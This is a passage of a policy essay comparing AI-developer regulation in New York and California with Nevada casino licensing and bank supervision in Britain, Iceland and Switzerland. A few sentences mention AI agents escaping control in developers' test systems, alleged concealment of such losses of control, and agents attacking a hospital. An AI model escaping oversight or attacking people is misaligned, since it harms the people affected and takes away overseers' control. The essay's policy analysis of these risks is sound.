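New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way, but after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version has no such ban, and its maximum penalties are a tenth as large. It also defines a large developer as a company with revenue of at least $500 million, rather than one that had spent over $100 million on computing for training.

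Technology companies had lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change the bill. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments the following March. According to DWT, she said the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the ban on "unreasonable" risk, since developers could not be sure in advance what it covered, but it does not explain the smaller penalties, because a $10 million limit is as specific as a $1 million one. A wish to match California's law would better explain most of the changes. If that was the reason, the concessions that companies won in Sacramento also weakened New York's law.

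Large developers must share the operating costs of New York's new oversight office. Kwak warns that an agency can become too friendly to companies that fund it. His worst example is a federal savings bank regulator that seemed to offer lax supervision to attract fee-paying banks. The risk in New York is smaller, because a developer can't choose a different office to supervise it.

None of the five leading developers has its headquarters in New York, yet the industry obtained a weaker law there too. An industry can evidently influence a state's legislation without being a large part of its tax base. Stigler's theory would predict this, because the companies have as much reason to organize against a costly law in New York as in California.

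### What policy experts saw in 2024

In January and February 2024, before any of these laws existed, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

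Experts cited agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in 9, and status and the media in 7 each. They cited donations and gifts in only 4. One former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another interviewee said elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

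Most of the experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. Most feared weak regulation, or none. The sample was small, and showing the experts a list may have led them to mention things they would otherwise have left out. Wei and colleagues also cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them.

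The experts worried that companies would set the agenda for regulation by publishing voluntary safety policies that governments would then copy, and this concern now looks well founded. SB 53's central requirement is a safety framework of the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published. This may be sensible, because those companies had thought about the problem longer than anyone in Sacramento. But it also means the law requires relatively little of them that they were not already doing.

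*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

### Evidence that the industry can lose

If AI developers controlled California's legislature, SB 53 would probably not exist. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European Union's voluntary AI code as complying with the state's requirements. It also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, for all his documents about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. The bill passed anyway. That year, California also required companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are talking to an AI, but Newsom vetoed a stricter bill to protect children from such chatbots.

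Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes, which made it harder for opponents to argue that the industry could not operate under the law. The endorsement is weaker evidence that the law is strict. A company may back a rule because it cares about safety, or because the rule requires little change from it and makes competitors match what it already does. Either motive could also explain OpenAI's 2026 request for a stronger SB 53.

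The companies have also spent heavily on elections. Leaders of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a super PAC with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a campaign group that can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Meta put $20 million into another super PAC that focused on California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supported AI safeguards, so AI money went to both sides. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November's elections while groups that favored safety did well.

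That result is what Peltzman's version of the theory would predict for an issue that voters care about. It does not show that money has no effect, since the far better-funded opponents of California's billionaire tax won on the same day. Campaign money can also influence legislators before an election. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator drops a bill for that reason, election results will not reflect it.

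### Rules that burden smaller rivals

The experts feared weak rules, but Wei and colleagues noted that most commentators who spoke of capture in AI policy meant the opposite, that large developers want strict regulation because small competitors can't afford to comply. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it, and noted that America's airline regulator had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. Even useful rules can favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of drug trials, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010, which drove many small banks out of business.

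If a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. The large company might gladly accept the cost if the law would drive the smaller one out of business.

There is little evidence that frontier AI firms are seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Experts raised the possibility in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one of them dismissed it, saying that a company that can spend a billion dollars training a model can afford to comply with a safety law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers.

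SB 53 also spares smaller developers its heaviest duties. Wiener raised the law's revenue threshold, which people worried about weak regulation may see as too lenient on some developers, and people worried about barriers to competition may see as protecting small companies from their largest rivals.

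## Reputation as a reason to be strict: Nevada and casinos

A state that depends on an industry for revenue may have to regulate it strictly to protect that revenue. Nevada raises about 17% of its General Fund from casinos' winnings. If Romano's argument about Delaware applies here too, such dependence should reassure the casinos and worry everyone else. Nevada's legislature drew the opposite conclusion in *NRS 463.0129*, part of the Nevada Revised Statutes, where it called gambling "vitally important to the economy of the State" and declared that "Public confidence and trust can only be maintained by strict regulation".

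The argument has four premises:

1. Customers cannot check the industry's honesty for themselves, so they buy from it only while they trust it.
2. A scandal at one company makes people distrust every company in the same place.
3. Outsiders who lose trust can hurt the whole industry, either by staying away or by getting a higher government to tax or ban it.
4. The host would lose more from that than from punishing the company responsible.

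Suppose an industry pays its host $1 billion a year, and a scandal would cut that by a tenth for five years, a loss of $500 million. One large company has broken the rules, and acting against it would cost the host $40 million. If there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover the violation and see that the host ignored it, doing nothing has an expected cost of $100 million, so the host should act. A host that earned only $100 million a year from the industry would expect to lose $10 million by doing nothing, so it would do better to ignore the violation. In this example, greater dependence on the industry makes the host stricter.

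If outsiders have only a 5% chance of finding out, the first host's expected loss falls to $25 million, and it too would save money by doing nothing. Fear for its reputation therefore gives a host good reason to punish violations that are about to become public, but much less reason to look for hidden ones.

### From tax collection to licensing

Nevada legalized casino gambling in 1931 and left licensing mostly to local officials. In 1945 the state began taxing casinos' winnings and made its Tax Commission responsible for licenses. The commission's main job was to collect money, and one of its members, William Moore, helped run the Last Frontier casino in Las Vegas.

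In November 1950 a U.S. Senate committee investigating organized crime, led by Estes Kefauver, came to Las Vegas. It found that several men with long histories in illegal gambling held Nevada licenses, and concluded that licensing had not kept criminals out. The next year Congress put a 10% tax on bets with bookmakers, and Nevada's senator Pat McCarran helped exempt casino games. Casinos keep only about 5% of what people bet on American roulette, so a 10% tax on each bet would have forced them to close their roulette tables.

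Nevada's legislature created the Gaming Control Board, with its own investigators, in 1955. Four years later it ended the Tax Commission's role in regulating gambling and gave the final decisions to a new Gaming Commission. The state also faced pressure at home, because the *Las Vegas Sun* had reported in 1954 that mobsters secretly owned part of a hotel on the Las Vegas Strip. But federal officials remained the greater danger. In 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy planned a large raid on Nevada's casinos, and Governor Grant Sawyer flew to Washington to talk him out of it.

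Gamblers kept coming to Las Vegas throughout these years, even though newspapers nationwide had covered the mob's role there. So the state had more reason to worry about Congress than about losing customers.

The new system did not get rid of organized crime quickly. In the 1970s, mobsters from the Midwest were taking cash from the Stardust casino before anyone recorded it for tax. State agents uncovered part of the theft in a 1976 raid, but it took FBI wiretaps to show which crime families were behind it. Nevada eventually used its strongest power against a big resort in 1980, when it closed the Aladdin's casino after a federal jury in Detroit had convicted several people of letting hidden owners control it.

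### What a Nevada license involves

The three-member Gaming Control Board and its staff investigate casinos and file complaints. The five-member Gaming Commission decides who gets a license and whom to punish, so the officials who accuse a casino do not also judge it.

Applicants for a casino license have to show that they are suitable, and so do a casino's senior executives and large owners. Nevada's NRS 463.150 requires information about them, including their "antecedents, habits, character, associates." Agents go through tax returns and bank records and interview former business partners, sometimes abroad, and the applicant pays for the agents' time and travel.

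Nobody has a right to a Nevada gaming license, which the policy clause calls a "revocable privilege". This gives Nevada an advantage over most regulators because it can reject an applicant for associating with disreputable people, whereas California has to prove in court that OpenAI broke a law.

Once a casino is open, agents can enter without notice and examine its books and machines. Casinos must also follow detailed rules on counting and recording cash. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *What's New* page, the latest version of these rules took effect on December 1, 2026.

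The state also keeps a list, known as the Black Book, of people whom casinos must keep out. Under section 463.151 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a person can be listed for having a reputation that would damage public trust in the industry. The Nevada Independent's *Caesars CEO* reported that the list had only 37 names in November 2025, while Caesars alone had banned more than 7,000 people. The Black Book is therefore partly a way of showing the public that the state keeps criminals out.

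Nevada also regulates what its casino companies do outside the state. *NRS 463.720* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2017) bars licensees operating elsewhere from breaking local gambling laws or doing anything that brings discredit on Nevada. In January 2026 the board asked for more reporting and background checks on licensees' online gambling businesses outside the state, according to a law firm bulletin (Fabius, King and colleagues, 2026). The reputation argument explains this well, since a scandal at a Las Vegas company's casino in Macau could also embarrass Nevada.

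Revoking a big casino's license would put thousands of people out of work, which could make the threat hard to believe. The legislature addressed this by letting a casino stay open under a supervisor after its owners lose their license. Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463B.050* explains the policy by the harm that a closure could do to employees, creditors and the local economy. In its 2024 complaint against Resorts World, the board asked for a supervisor to be appointed if the commission suspended or revoked the resort's license, according to Ballard Spahr's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Alleges Casino AML Failures*.

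### The resort fines of 2025 and 2026

To prevent money laundering, federal law requires casinos to find out where a big gambler's money comes from and to report suspicious transactions. Between March 2025 and August 2026, Nevada fined five large resort operators a total of $39.5 million for failing to meet such requirements. Four of the cases involved Mathew Bowyer, an illegal bookmaker from California.

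| Operator | Conduct | State fine | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resorts World | Let Bowyer lose over $1.2 million in two months without establishing where he got it | $10.5 million | About 0.2% (parent company) |
| MGM | Let two illegal bookmakers gamble, though executives had suspicions about Bowyer in 2015 | $8.5 million | 0.05% |
| Wynn | Let foreign gamblers move money through unlicensed businesses | $5.5 million | 0.08% |
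| Caesars | Rated Bowyer "high risk" in 2019 but did not ban him until 2024 | $7.8 million | 0.07% |
| Venetian | Accepted $22.3 million in deposits from Bowyer, though an employee knew in 2019 that he was a bookmaker | $7.2 million | Not public |

Money Laundering News (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the MGM and Caesars cases. Details of the other Bowyer cases come from The Nevada Independent's *Resorts World Las Vegas agrees to pay $10.5 million fine* and *Venetian to pay $7.2M fine to Nevada for dealings with illegal bookmaker*. The revenue figures are worldwide and cover 2025, except those for Caesars and Resorts World, which cover 2024. MGM's revenue was $17.5 billion, according to ReadWrite's *MGM Resorts sees revenue and profit growth in 2025 results*, and Wynn's was $7.14 billion, according to AP's *Wynn* (2026).

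These fines are small. Wynn's Las Vegas resorts took in $688.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Wynn Resorts reports revenue increase*. That is about $7.5 million a day, which is more than Wynn's fine. Still, as a share of revenue, MGM's fine was about ten times SB 53's maximum penalty for a company with OpenAI's $20 billion in revenue.

The board's chairman, Mike Dreitzer, defended the Caesars fine by noting that it was three times what the company had won from Bowyer. But a fine of that size still leaves a casino ahead, on average, if the chance of being caught is below one in three. The Venetian paid twice what Bowyer had lost there, which raises the break-even point to one in two. Bowyer gambled at Caesars for about seven years, so the chance of being caught was probably lower than either figure. Rosa Solis-Rainey, one of the five commissioners, voted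 against the Caesars settlement because she wanted a higher fine, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Gaming regulators approve $7.8M fine against Caesars*.

Nevada mostly acted after federal investigators had. The year before the state fine, Fortune (2024) reported that MGM Grand and the Cosmopolitan had agreed to pay $7.45 million in a federal case. Caesars banned Bowyer only after news broke of his legal trouble over illegal bookmaking. Resorts World is the least clear case. The state filed its complaint in August 2024 without waiting for federal action against the resort, but local reporters had revealed the previous year that federal tax investigators were looking into Las Vegas casinos. *Wave of anti-money laundering sanctions has Strip's attention, says Venetian's attorney* (Gentry, 2026) quotes Richard Schuetz, a former California gambling regulator, who credits "the feds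 and the press" with uncovering more than the casinos or the board did and calls this an "unequivocal failure".

The federal government also took far more money than Nevada in the Wynn case. The company forfeited $130.1 million in September 2024 and admitted that it had used unlicensed businesses to move gamblers' funds, according to the IRS's *Wynn Las Vegas forfeits $130 million* (2024). Some customers had also gambled through stand-ins to avoid giving their names. Nevada's $5.5 million fine came eight months later. State agents knew about the federal investigation while it was under way, as The Nevada Independent's *Wynn agrees to settle anti-money laundering violation, pay $5.5 million fine* reported, so the board may have been waiting for it to finish. Las Vegas Sands paid federal authorities $47.4 million in 2013 over similar allegations and paid the state $2 million in 2016. In both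 cases, the federal government got about 24 times as much as Nevada. MGM's state fine, however, was slightly larger than its federal one.

A Nevada gaming commissioner, Brian Krolicki, told Resorts World that the lesson was the "reputational risk", not the size of the penalty, according to The Nevada Independent's *Gaming Commission accepts $10.5M settlement to end case against Resorts World* (2025). Most gamblers probably don't care where other players get their money as long as the games are fair, so a casino that takes a bookmaker's money probably loses few customers. Nevada's largest fine, $20 million in 2019, punished Wynn Resorts for failing to act on allegations that its founder, Steve Wynn, had sexually abused employees. Two months later Massachusetts, where the company was about to open one casino, fined it $35 million over the same allegations.

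Personal ties may also have softened Nevada's approach. George Markantonis, who ran the Venetian while Bowyer was gambling there, now sits on the Gaming Commission. He and another commissioner stayed out of the Venetian decision, leaving three to decide. Resorts World had appointed a former governor and a former chairman of the Gaming Control Board as directors by the time the commission heard its case. All of this may be proper, but Kwak's account of bank regulators shows why it matters who officials see as their peers.

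Background checks did not prevent these failures either. Scott Sibella ran MGM Grand when it was accepting money from illegal bookmakers. He later became president of Resorts World and received a full license after what The Nevada Independent describes as a background and character investigation. The state revoked his license in December 2024, after he pleaded guilty in federal court, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

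Since then Nevada has tightened its rules. In April 2026 the commission required casinos to name a person responsible for preventing money laundering (Nevada Gaming Commission, 2026, *NGC Reg. 5*). Casinos must also report when certain compliance staff leave (Nevada Gaming Control Board, 2026, *NGC Regulation 5 Guidance and Requirements*). That could alert the state to cases like that of Preston Banks, a former federal financial-crime specialist, who alleges in a September lawsuit that Resorts World fired him after he filed 50 reports of suspicious activity (Tupikova, 2026, *Ex-FinCEN Veteran Sues Resorts World Over Firing After 50 Suspicious Reports*). In December, regulators recommended requiring casinos with more than $1 million in revenue to share information about money laundering (Johnny K., 2026, *Nevada Moves to Require Casino AML Information Sharing*). Such sharing might have helped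 with Bowyer, whom other casinos had banned as early as 2017.

Nevada has punished its largest companies in public, even during a weak period for Las Vegas, when MGM's revenue on the Strip was falling. But none of the fines put much of the state's income at risk, and casinos on the Strip could not credibly have threatened to leave. This record is what one would expect from a host that mainly fears exposure.

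### New Jersey's strict start

New Jersey's voters allowed casinos in Atlantic City in 1976, and the state set out to be stricter than Nevada. It kept inspectors in every casino during opening hours and required even hotel staff to register with the state. In 1985 regulators refused a license to Hilton, which already ran casinos in Nevada, partly because of its long association with a lawyer whom investigators linked to organized crime. Hilton had to sell its nearly finished hotel.

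The two states later disagreed about MGM's partnership in Macau with Pansy Ho, whose father Stanley had controlled gambling there for decades. Nevada approved it, but in 2009 New Jersey's investigators judged her unsuitable because of her financial ties to her father and his alleged links to Chinese organized crime. New Jersey held to its rules, and MGM chose to keep its partner and leave the state, agreeing to sell its half of the Borgata, Atlantic City's most successful casino.

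By then Atlantic City was losing business to new casinos in Pennsylvania. Its gambling revenue fell from $5.2 billion in 2006 to about $3.6 billion in 2010. In 2011 New Jersey stopped requiring inspectors to be in casinos at all times and moved most daily supervision to another agency with fewer staff. It let MGM return in September 2014, the year four of the city's twelve casinos closed. MGM had changed its Macau business in the meantime, and Ho owned less of it, so New Jersey had some reason besides money for its decision.

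New Jersey cut costs when customers had other places to gamble. If reputation were the main reason for strictness, a struggling host should be especially careful to protect it. Some of the old rules were probably wasteful, and nobody needed to investigate every hotel worker. But the state had been able to afford the rules when it had the only legal casinos on the East Coast.

### Honest games and problem gamblers

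Nevada protects gamblers from rigged games much better than from addiction. Its policy clause lists what public trust depends on: honest and competitive games, tolerable conditions for neighbors, protection for casinos' creditors, and freedom from crime. The list does not include protection for people who cannot stop gambling. Nevada had no state fund for treating gambling addiction until 2005, 74 years after it legalized casinos. New Jersey has let people ban themselves from all its casinos since 2001, while Nevada long left such bans to individual companies.

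The reputation argument explains the difference in treatment. A cheated customer blames the casino and may warn others about Las Vegas, but someone who loses too much at an honest game often blames himself. Nevada also gains from his losses. If a visitor from Ohio loses $20,000 a year that he cannot afford, Nevada collects $1,350 in tax at the 6.75% rate, while his family and creditors in Ohio bear most of the consequences. A host that acts to protect its reputation will tend to overlook harm that does not damage it. That would be true even if, as a defender of Nevada could say, adults may spend their money as they like and a casino owes them only an honest game.

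### Whether scandals would make California strict

Las Vegas casinos share a location, so a scandal at one may put people off the others. AI developers do not depend on California's reputation in this way. A Norwegian hospital choosing between an American model and a French one compares prices and performance, and probably gives little thought to who regulates the developer.

If one of the models then failed badly, the hospital would blame the developer, or perhaps AI in general. A general backlash would hurt California more than any other state, because so many of the companies are there. But it would also hurt developers in Texas and Paris, however strict their own regulators had been. California would therefore bear the whole burden of supervising its companies strictly but share the benefit with its rivals. Strict supervision also could not fully protect California, since a disaster at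 a developer elsewhere might set off the same backlash.

Many failures at AI developers also stay hidden. The Hugging Face break-in became public partly because the victim was another company, which could investigate for itself. When an agent escapes control inside a developer's own test systems, there may be no outside victim to notice. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public. A state that worried only about scandals would have had little reason to ask about them.

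Outsiders can punish AI developers. Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and Congress has far more power over the industry than any foreign regulator. But Italy acted against only one California developer, whereas the threat that changed Nevada in the 1950s was a federal tax or raid that would have hit all the state's casinos at once.

A casino with loaded dice cheats its own customers, who can stop coming, but the worst AI accidents could hurt people who never bought the product, such as patients at a hospital that an AI agent attacks. The companies that use the model might keep using it, just as gamblers kept visiting casinos that accepted a bookmaker's money. So California's fear for its reputation is a better reason to stop chatbots from misleading their users than to stop agents from attacking strangers.

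This could change if buyers started to look for a California license. Hospitals and banks might insist on models from developers that a trusted state inspects, and insurers might charge less to cover them. California would then lose money if its inspections became a formality, much as Nevada would if people thought its slot machines were rigged. No such license exists yet, and SB 53 does not create one.

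### Licensing tools for AI developers

California could still borrow some of Nevada's methods. The most useful is probably the power to enter a company's premises without notice and examine its records. SB 53 relies mainly on what developers write about themselves, so inspectors who could read test logs would be much more likely to find an incident that a company had not reported. The inspectors would need to understand the logs, which is harder than auditing a casino's cash. The companies could pay for the inspections, as casino applicants do for theirs.

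Nevada's new rules on compliance staff would also be easy to copy. A state could require each AI developer to name the person responsible for safety and to report when that person leaves. One resignation would not prove anything was wrong, but several in a year would give the state a reason to ask questions. The state could also require developers to warn one another about customers they had caught using models for cyberattacks, as Nevada may soon require casinos to do with suspected money launderers.

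Licensing executives for their character seems less promising. Sibella passed Nevada's investigation although he had already let bookmakers gamble at MGM Grand. Many of the dangers in AI come from honest people making mistakes, which a check for criminal associates would not catch. If officials could refuse a license without proving a violation, a governor could also use that power against a company that had criticized him or paid for an opponent's campaign. A state that adopted this kind of license would need written standards and appeals to a court, which would give developers stronger protection than Nevada gives casinos.

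If California revoked a developer's license, hospitals and businesses that relied on its models would suffer, so officials would hesitate. A supervisor could make the threat more believable by keeping the existing models running while stopping work on new ones. But a supervisor might preserve less of a developer's value than a casino's, because a casino's value is largely in its building, while a developer's researchers could resign the next day and join a competitor.

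Casinos accept Nevada's intrusive rules partly because the Strip is worth so much to them and they cannot move it. California could get some of the same leverage by requiring a license to sell a model in the state, wherever the developer trained it.

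## When the harm falls outside the host: London, Zurich and New York

When a visitor from Ohio gambles away money he cannot afford to lose, Nevada collects the tax and Ohio bears most of the damage. A host's temptation to overlook such damage depends on its share of harm, the fraction of the damage from an industry's failures that falls on the host's own residents.

Suppose a safety rule would cost the host K a year in lost taxes and wages, and would prevent expected damage of D a year. If h is the host's share of harm, a government that looks after only its own residents adopts the rule when

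hD > K

A government that counted everyone equally would adopt the rule whenever D is greater than K. As h gets smaller, the host will refuse a larger number of worthwhile rules.

California has about 39.5 million people, roughly 0.5% of the world's population and 11.5% of the US population. If AI accidents are equally likely to hurt anyone in the world, a safety rule has to prevent more than $200 of damage for every dollar it costs California before the state gains. If the accidents hurt only Americans, the rule has to prevent about $9 of damage per dollar.

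The same reasoning affects how strictly a host will regulate. Suppose AI accidents cause $1.6 billion of expected damage a year, and California can take up to five safety measures. Each costs the state $60 million a year and halves the remaining damage.

| Measure | Damage it prevents | California's part if the damage is spread across the U.S. | California's part if it is spread across the world |
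|---|---|---|---|
| First | $800 million | $92 million | $4 million |
| Second | $400 million | $46 million | $2 million |
| Third | $200 million | $23 million | $1 million |
| Fourth | $100 million | $11.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Fifth | $50 million | $5.8 million | $0.25 million |

A government that counted harm to everyone would take four measures. California would take one if all the victims were American, and none if they were spread around the world.

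In some ways, the model understates California's incentive to regulate. The state's legislators may care about people who live elsewhere. California also produces nearly 4% of the world's output, so a cyberattack on businesses everywhere would cost it more than its share of the world's population would imply.

A host that counts only its own residents can also regulate too strictly. If California delayed a model that helps doctors, it would ignore the loss to patients in Ohio and Norway. This is part of Frazier's objection to state AI laws.

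Banks are a good test of the model, because a bank's failure can hurt its home country, foreigners or both.

### London before and after 2008

From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Britain's banks. Parliament had told it to consider the value of keeping the country competitive in international finance. Competitiveness was not one of the FSA's main objectives, but politicians cared about it a great deal. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw the agency as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business".

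In *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, wrote that before the financial crisis the agency's supervisors had assumed that markets would mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers could judge its risks better than officials. They checked whether a bank had proper procedures and seldom questioned its business strategy.

The banks they supervised this way included the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), whose balance sheet had grown larger than the British economy. The government put £45.5 billion into RBS to save it and had recovered only about £35 billion when it sold its last shares in 2025. The FSA's 2011 report on the failure mostly blamed the bank's managers but also criticized the FSA's supervision. It described years of political pressure for a "light touch" that would protect London's position. Turner thought that if the FSA had proposed much tougher rules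 before 2007, people would have complained that it was damaging London's competitiveness.

The share-of-harm model does not explain this failure well. British taxpayers bore a large part of the cost of RBS, so their government had good reason to be strict. But D in the model is expected damage, so a large share of the harm makes a host careful only if it believes the harm could happen. Before 2007, hardly anyone in government expected a big bank to fail. An official who puts the yearly chance of a £45 billion rescue at 1 in 10,000 will count it as a cost of £4.5 million a year, which is easy to ignore. At 1 in 50, the cost is £900 million a year.

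In 2012 Parliament passed a law that replaced the FSA with two new regulators and dropped the instruction about competitiveness. In 2023 it restored competitiveness as a secondary objective, which the regulators must pursue only as far as their main objectives and international standards allow. This is weaker than what politicians wanted before the crisis, because safety clearly comes first. But the regulators now have to promote competitiveness, which the FSA only had to keep in mind.

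### Iceland's foreign savers

Iceland's three largest banks had assets worth roughly nine times the country's yearly output when they collapsed within a few days of each other in October 2008. One of them, Landsbanki, had taken online savings under the name Icesave from more than 400,000 people in Britain and the Netherlands, while Iceland had about 320,000 people. Icesave was a branch of the Icelandic bank, not a separate British or Dutch company, so Iceland was its main supervisor. Iceland's deposit insurance fund was supposed to cover the first €20,887 in each account.

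The fund had far too little money. Iceland moved its own residents' deposits into new banks, where people could still use them, and left the Icesave accounts in the failed bank. Britain and the Netherlands repaid their savers and asked Iceland for about €4 billion. Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in two referendums, and in 2013 an international court ruled that the state did not have to make up the fund's shortfall. Landsbanki's remaining assets covered what the savers were owed, but not until 2016.

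Iceland therefore partly chose its own share of the harm, and did so after the banks had failed. A foreign saver who relied on Iceland's promise in 2007 could not have known that Icelanders would later vote on whether to keep it.

Icelanders suffered badly too. Their currency lost about half its value, and many had loans in foreign currencies. A parliamentary commission found in 2010 that the supervisor had been too small and too timid for banks that had grown so quickly. So Iceland may have failed less because it was indifferent to foreigners than because it was a very small country whose banks were too big for it to supervise.

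### Credit Suisse at home and abroad

Some of Credit Suisse's worst conduct hurt people far from Switzerland. From 2013 the bank arranged loans to state-owned companies in Mozambique, and part of the money was spent on bribes. When the full debt became public in 2016, foreign donors suspended aid to the government, and the country later defaulted. In 2021 the bank agreed to pay American and British authorities about $475 million. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, restricted the bank's lending to poor countries but had no power under Swiss law to fine it.

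In March 2023 customers were withdrawing so much money from Credit Suisse that the Swiss government arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to take it over in a single weekend. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses from the deal. UBS gave up that guarantee in August without using it, so taxpayers lost nothing, though they had taken on a large risk. Investors, many of them foreign, lost all of the roughly 16 billion francs they held in Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that FINMA, the financial regulator, had cancelled those bonds unlawfully, and FINMA appealed.

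A parliamentary inquiry held 79 hearings into the collapse of Credit Suisse. According to the summary from the Swiss Parliament (2024), the inquiry blamed the bank's leaders and found no official misconduct that had caused the crisis. But it criticized almost every part of the supervision. FINMA had opened one case after another against Credit Suisse without stopping the scandals. FINMA had also eased the bank's capital requirements in 2017, when a stricter way of valuing its subsidiaries would have forced the bank to raise a lot of money. Without that concession, Credit Suisse would have narrowly missed its requirements in 2021 and missed them by a wide margin in 2022.

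The inquiry also found that the government and parliament had paid too much attention to big banks' concerns, particularly from 2015 on, by repeatedly giving them more time to meet new rules. Switzerland had rescued UBS in 2008. If the fear of another rescue then made the country stricter, the effect seems to have worn off within about seven years.

The Swiss Parliament reports that Switzerland's too-big-to-fail banking law focused too heavily on the country itself, especially in its emergency planning, although the banks' business was international. This finding also fits the share-of-harm model closely, because Switzerland had prepared mainly for the damage it would suffer itself.

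### How much capital UBS must hold

The takeover left Switzerland with one global bank, UBS. Hirt, Luthi and Zhu put its balance sheet at about twice the size of the Swiss economy, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy it in a crisis. The government decided that UBS needed more equity, the shareholders' money that takes a bank's losses first.

The dispute is over the Swiss parent bank's foreign subsidiaries. According to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026), the parent must cover about 45% of their value with equity. It can cover another 17% with AT1 bonds, whose holders can lose their money in a crisis.

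Suppose a subsidiary worth $10 billion loses $4 billion of its value. The parent's equity falls by $4 billion, but the equity it needs for the subsidiary falls by only 45% of that, or $1.8 billion. The other $2.2 billion comes out of equity that was supposed to protect the parent's own business. If the parent had to cover the subsidiary fully with equity, the loss would leave the protection for its own business unchanged.

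The Swiss government proposed full cover in June 2025 and sent parliament a bill in April 2026. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) argued that shareholders should bear this risk instead of taxpayers. The government allowed seven years for the change. It also softened related rules on software and dropped others on tax assets after most of those it consulted objected.

| Date | Proposal | Equity cover for foreign subsidiaries | Extra capital |
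|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Government's first plan | 100% | $24–26 billion |
| April 2026 | Government's bill | 100% | About $20 billion |
| September 2026 | Upper-house committee | 50%, with up to 50% in AT1 bonds | About $13 billion, which could all be bonds |
| September 2026 | Full upper house | 90% | About $16 billion |

The 2025 amounts come from press reports, the April 2026 amount from the government and the last two from UBS, so they are only roughly comparable. UBS called the committee's version, described in WealthBriefing (2026), a "substantial tightening", although it was the mildest of the four.

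The upper house overruled its committee. It rejected full cover by 23 votes to 22, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026), and then approved 90% by 29 to 16. On November 24 a lower-house committee backed the same figure by 13 to 12. The full lower house was due to take up the bill in December. If it agrees with the upper house, parliament's work on the bill will be complete, but any changes would probably delay it until spring 2027. Once parliament passes the bill, opponents could force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures.

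UBS has hinted throughout that it might leave. Hirt and colleagues reported that in the summer of 2025 the bank was telling senior staff it increasingly needed to consider moving its headquarters, with London a favored destination. But people inside the bank said it did not intend to go and mainly wanted softer rules. That November, Bloomberg's *UBS Chair Spoke to Bessent Over Possible US Move, FT Reports* (2025) described private talks between the bank's chairman, Colm Kelleher, and the U.S. Treasury secretary.

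After the upper house voted in September 2026, UBS's leaders revived discussions about combining with a foreign bank, according to Hoffman's *UBS considers an exit from Switzerland* (2026). A week later Artisan Partners, an investment firm that owns more than 1.8% of UBS, urged UBS to leave the country. UBS replied that it wanted to keep operating from Switzerland, as Corriere del Ticino's *Artisan Partners esorta UBS a lasciare la Svizzera* (2026) reported.

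UBS's hints that it might move are more believable than an AI developer's threat to leave over SB 53. UBS puts the total cost of the capital it has to add since taking over Credit Suisse at about $2.5 billion a year. But moving would save only part of that, since Britain has similar rules on foreign subsidiaries.

### Whether fear of a rescue made Switzerland stricter

Switzerland has so far done fairly well on two of the tests of a credible host. It is tightening its rules for its largest bank, UBS, and both the upper house and the lower-house committee chose the tougher 90% after the bank hinted at leaving. According to Brussels Signal (2025), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, replied that the government does not decide where UBS has its headquarters. Bilanz's *Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz* (2026) judged that the upper house had defied the bank's lobbying,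 though at some risk to the country's competitiveness.

The lobbying probably still had some effect. Full cover lost by one vote, so the lobbying could easily have made the difference between 100% and 90%. UBS's estimate of the extra equity it needs because of the takeover and the new rules fell from $37 billion in April to $33 billion in the autumn.

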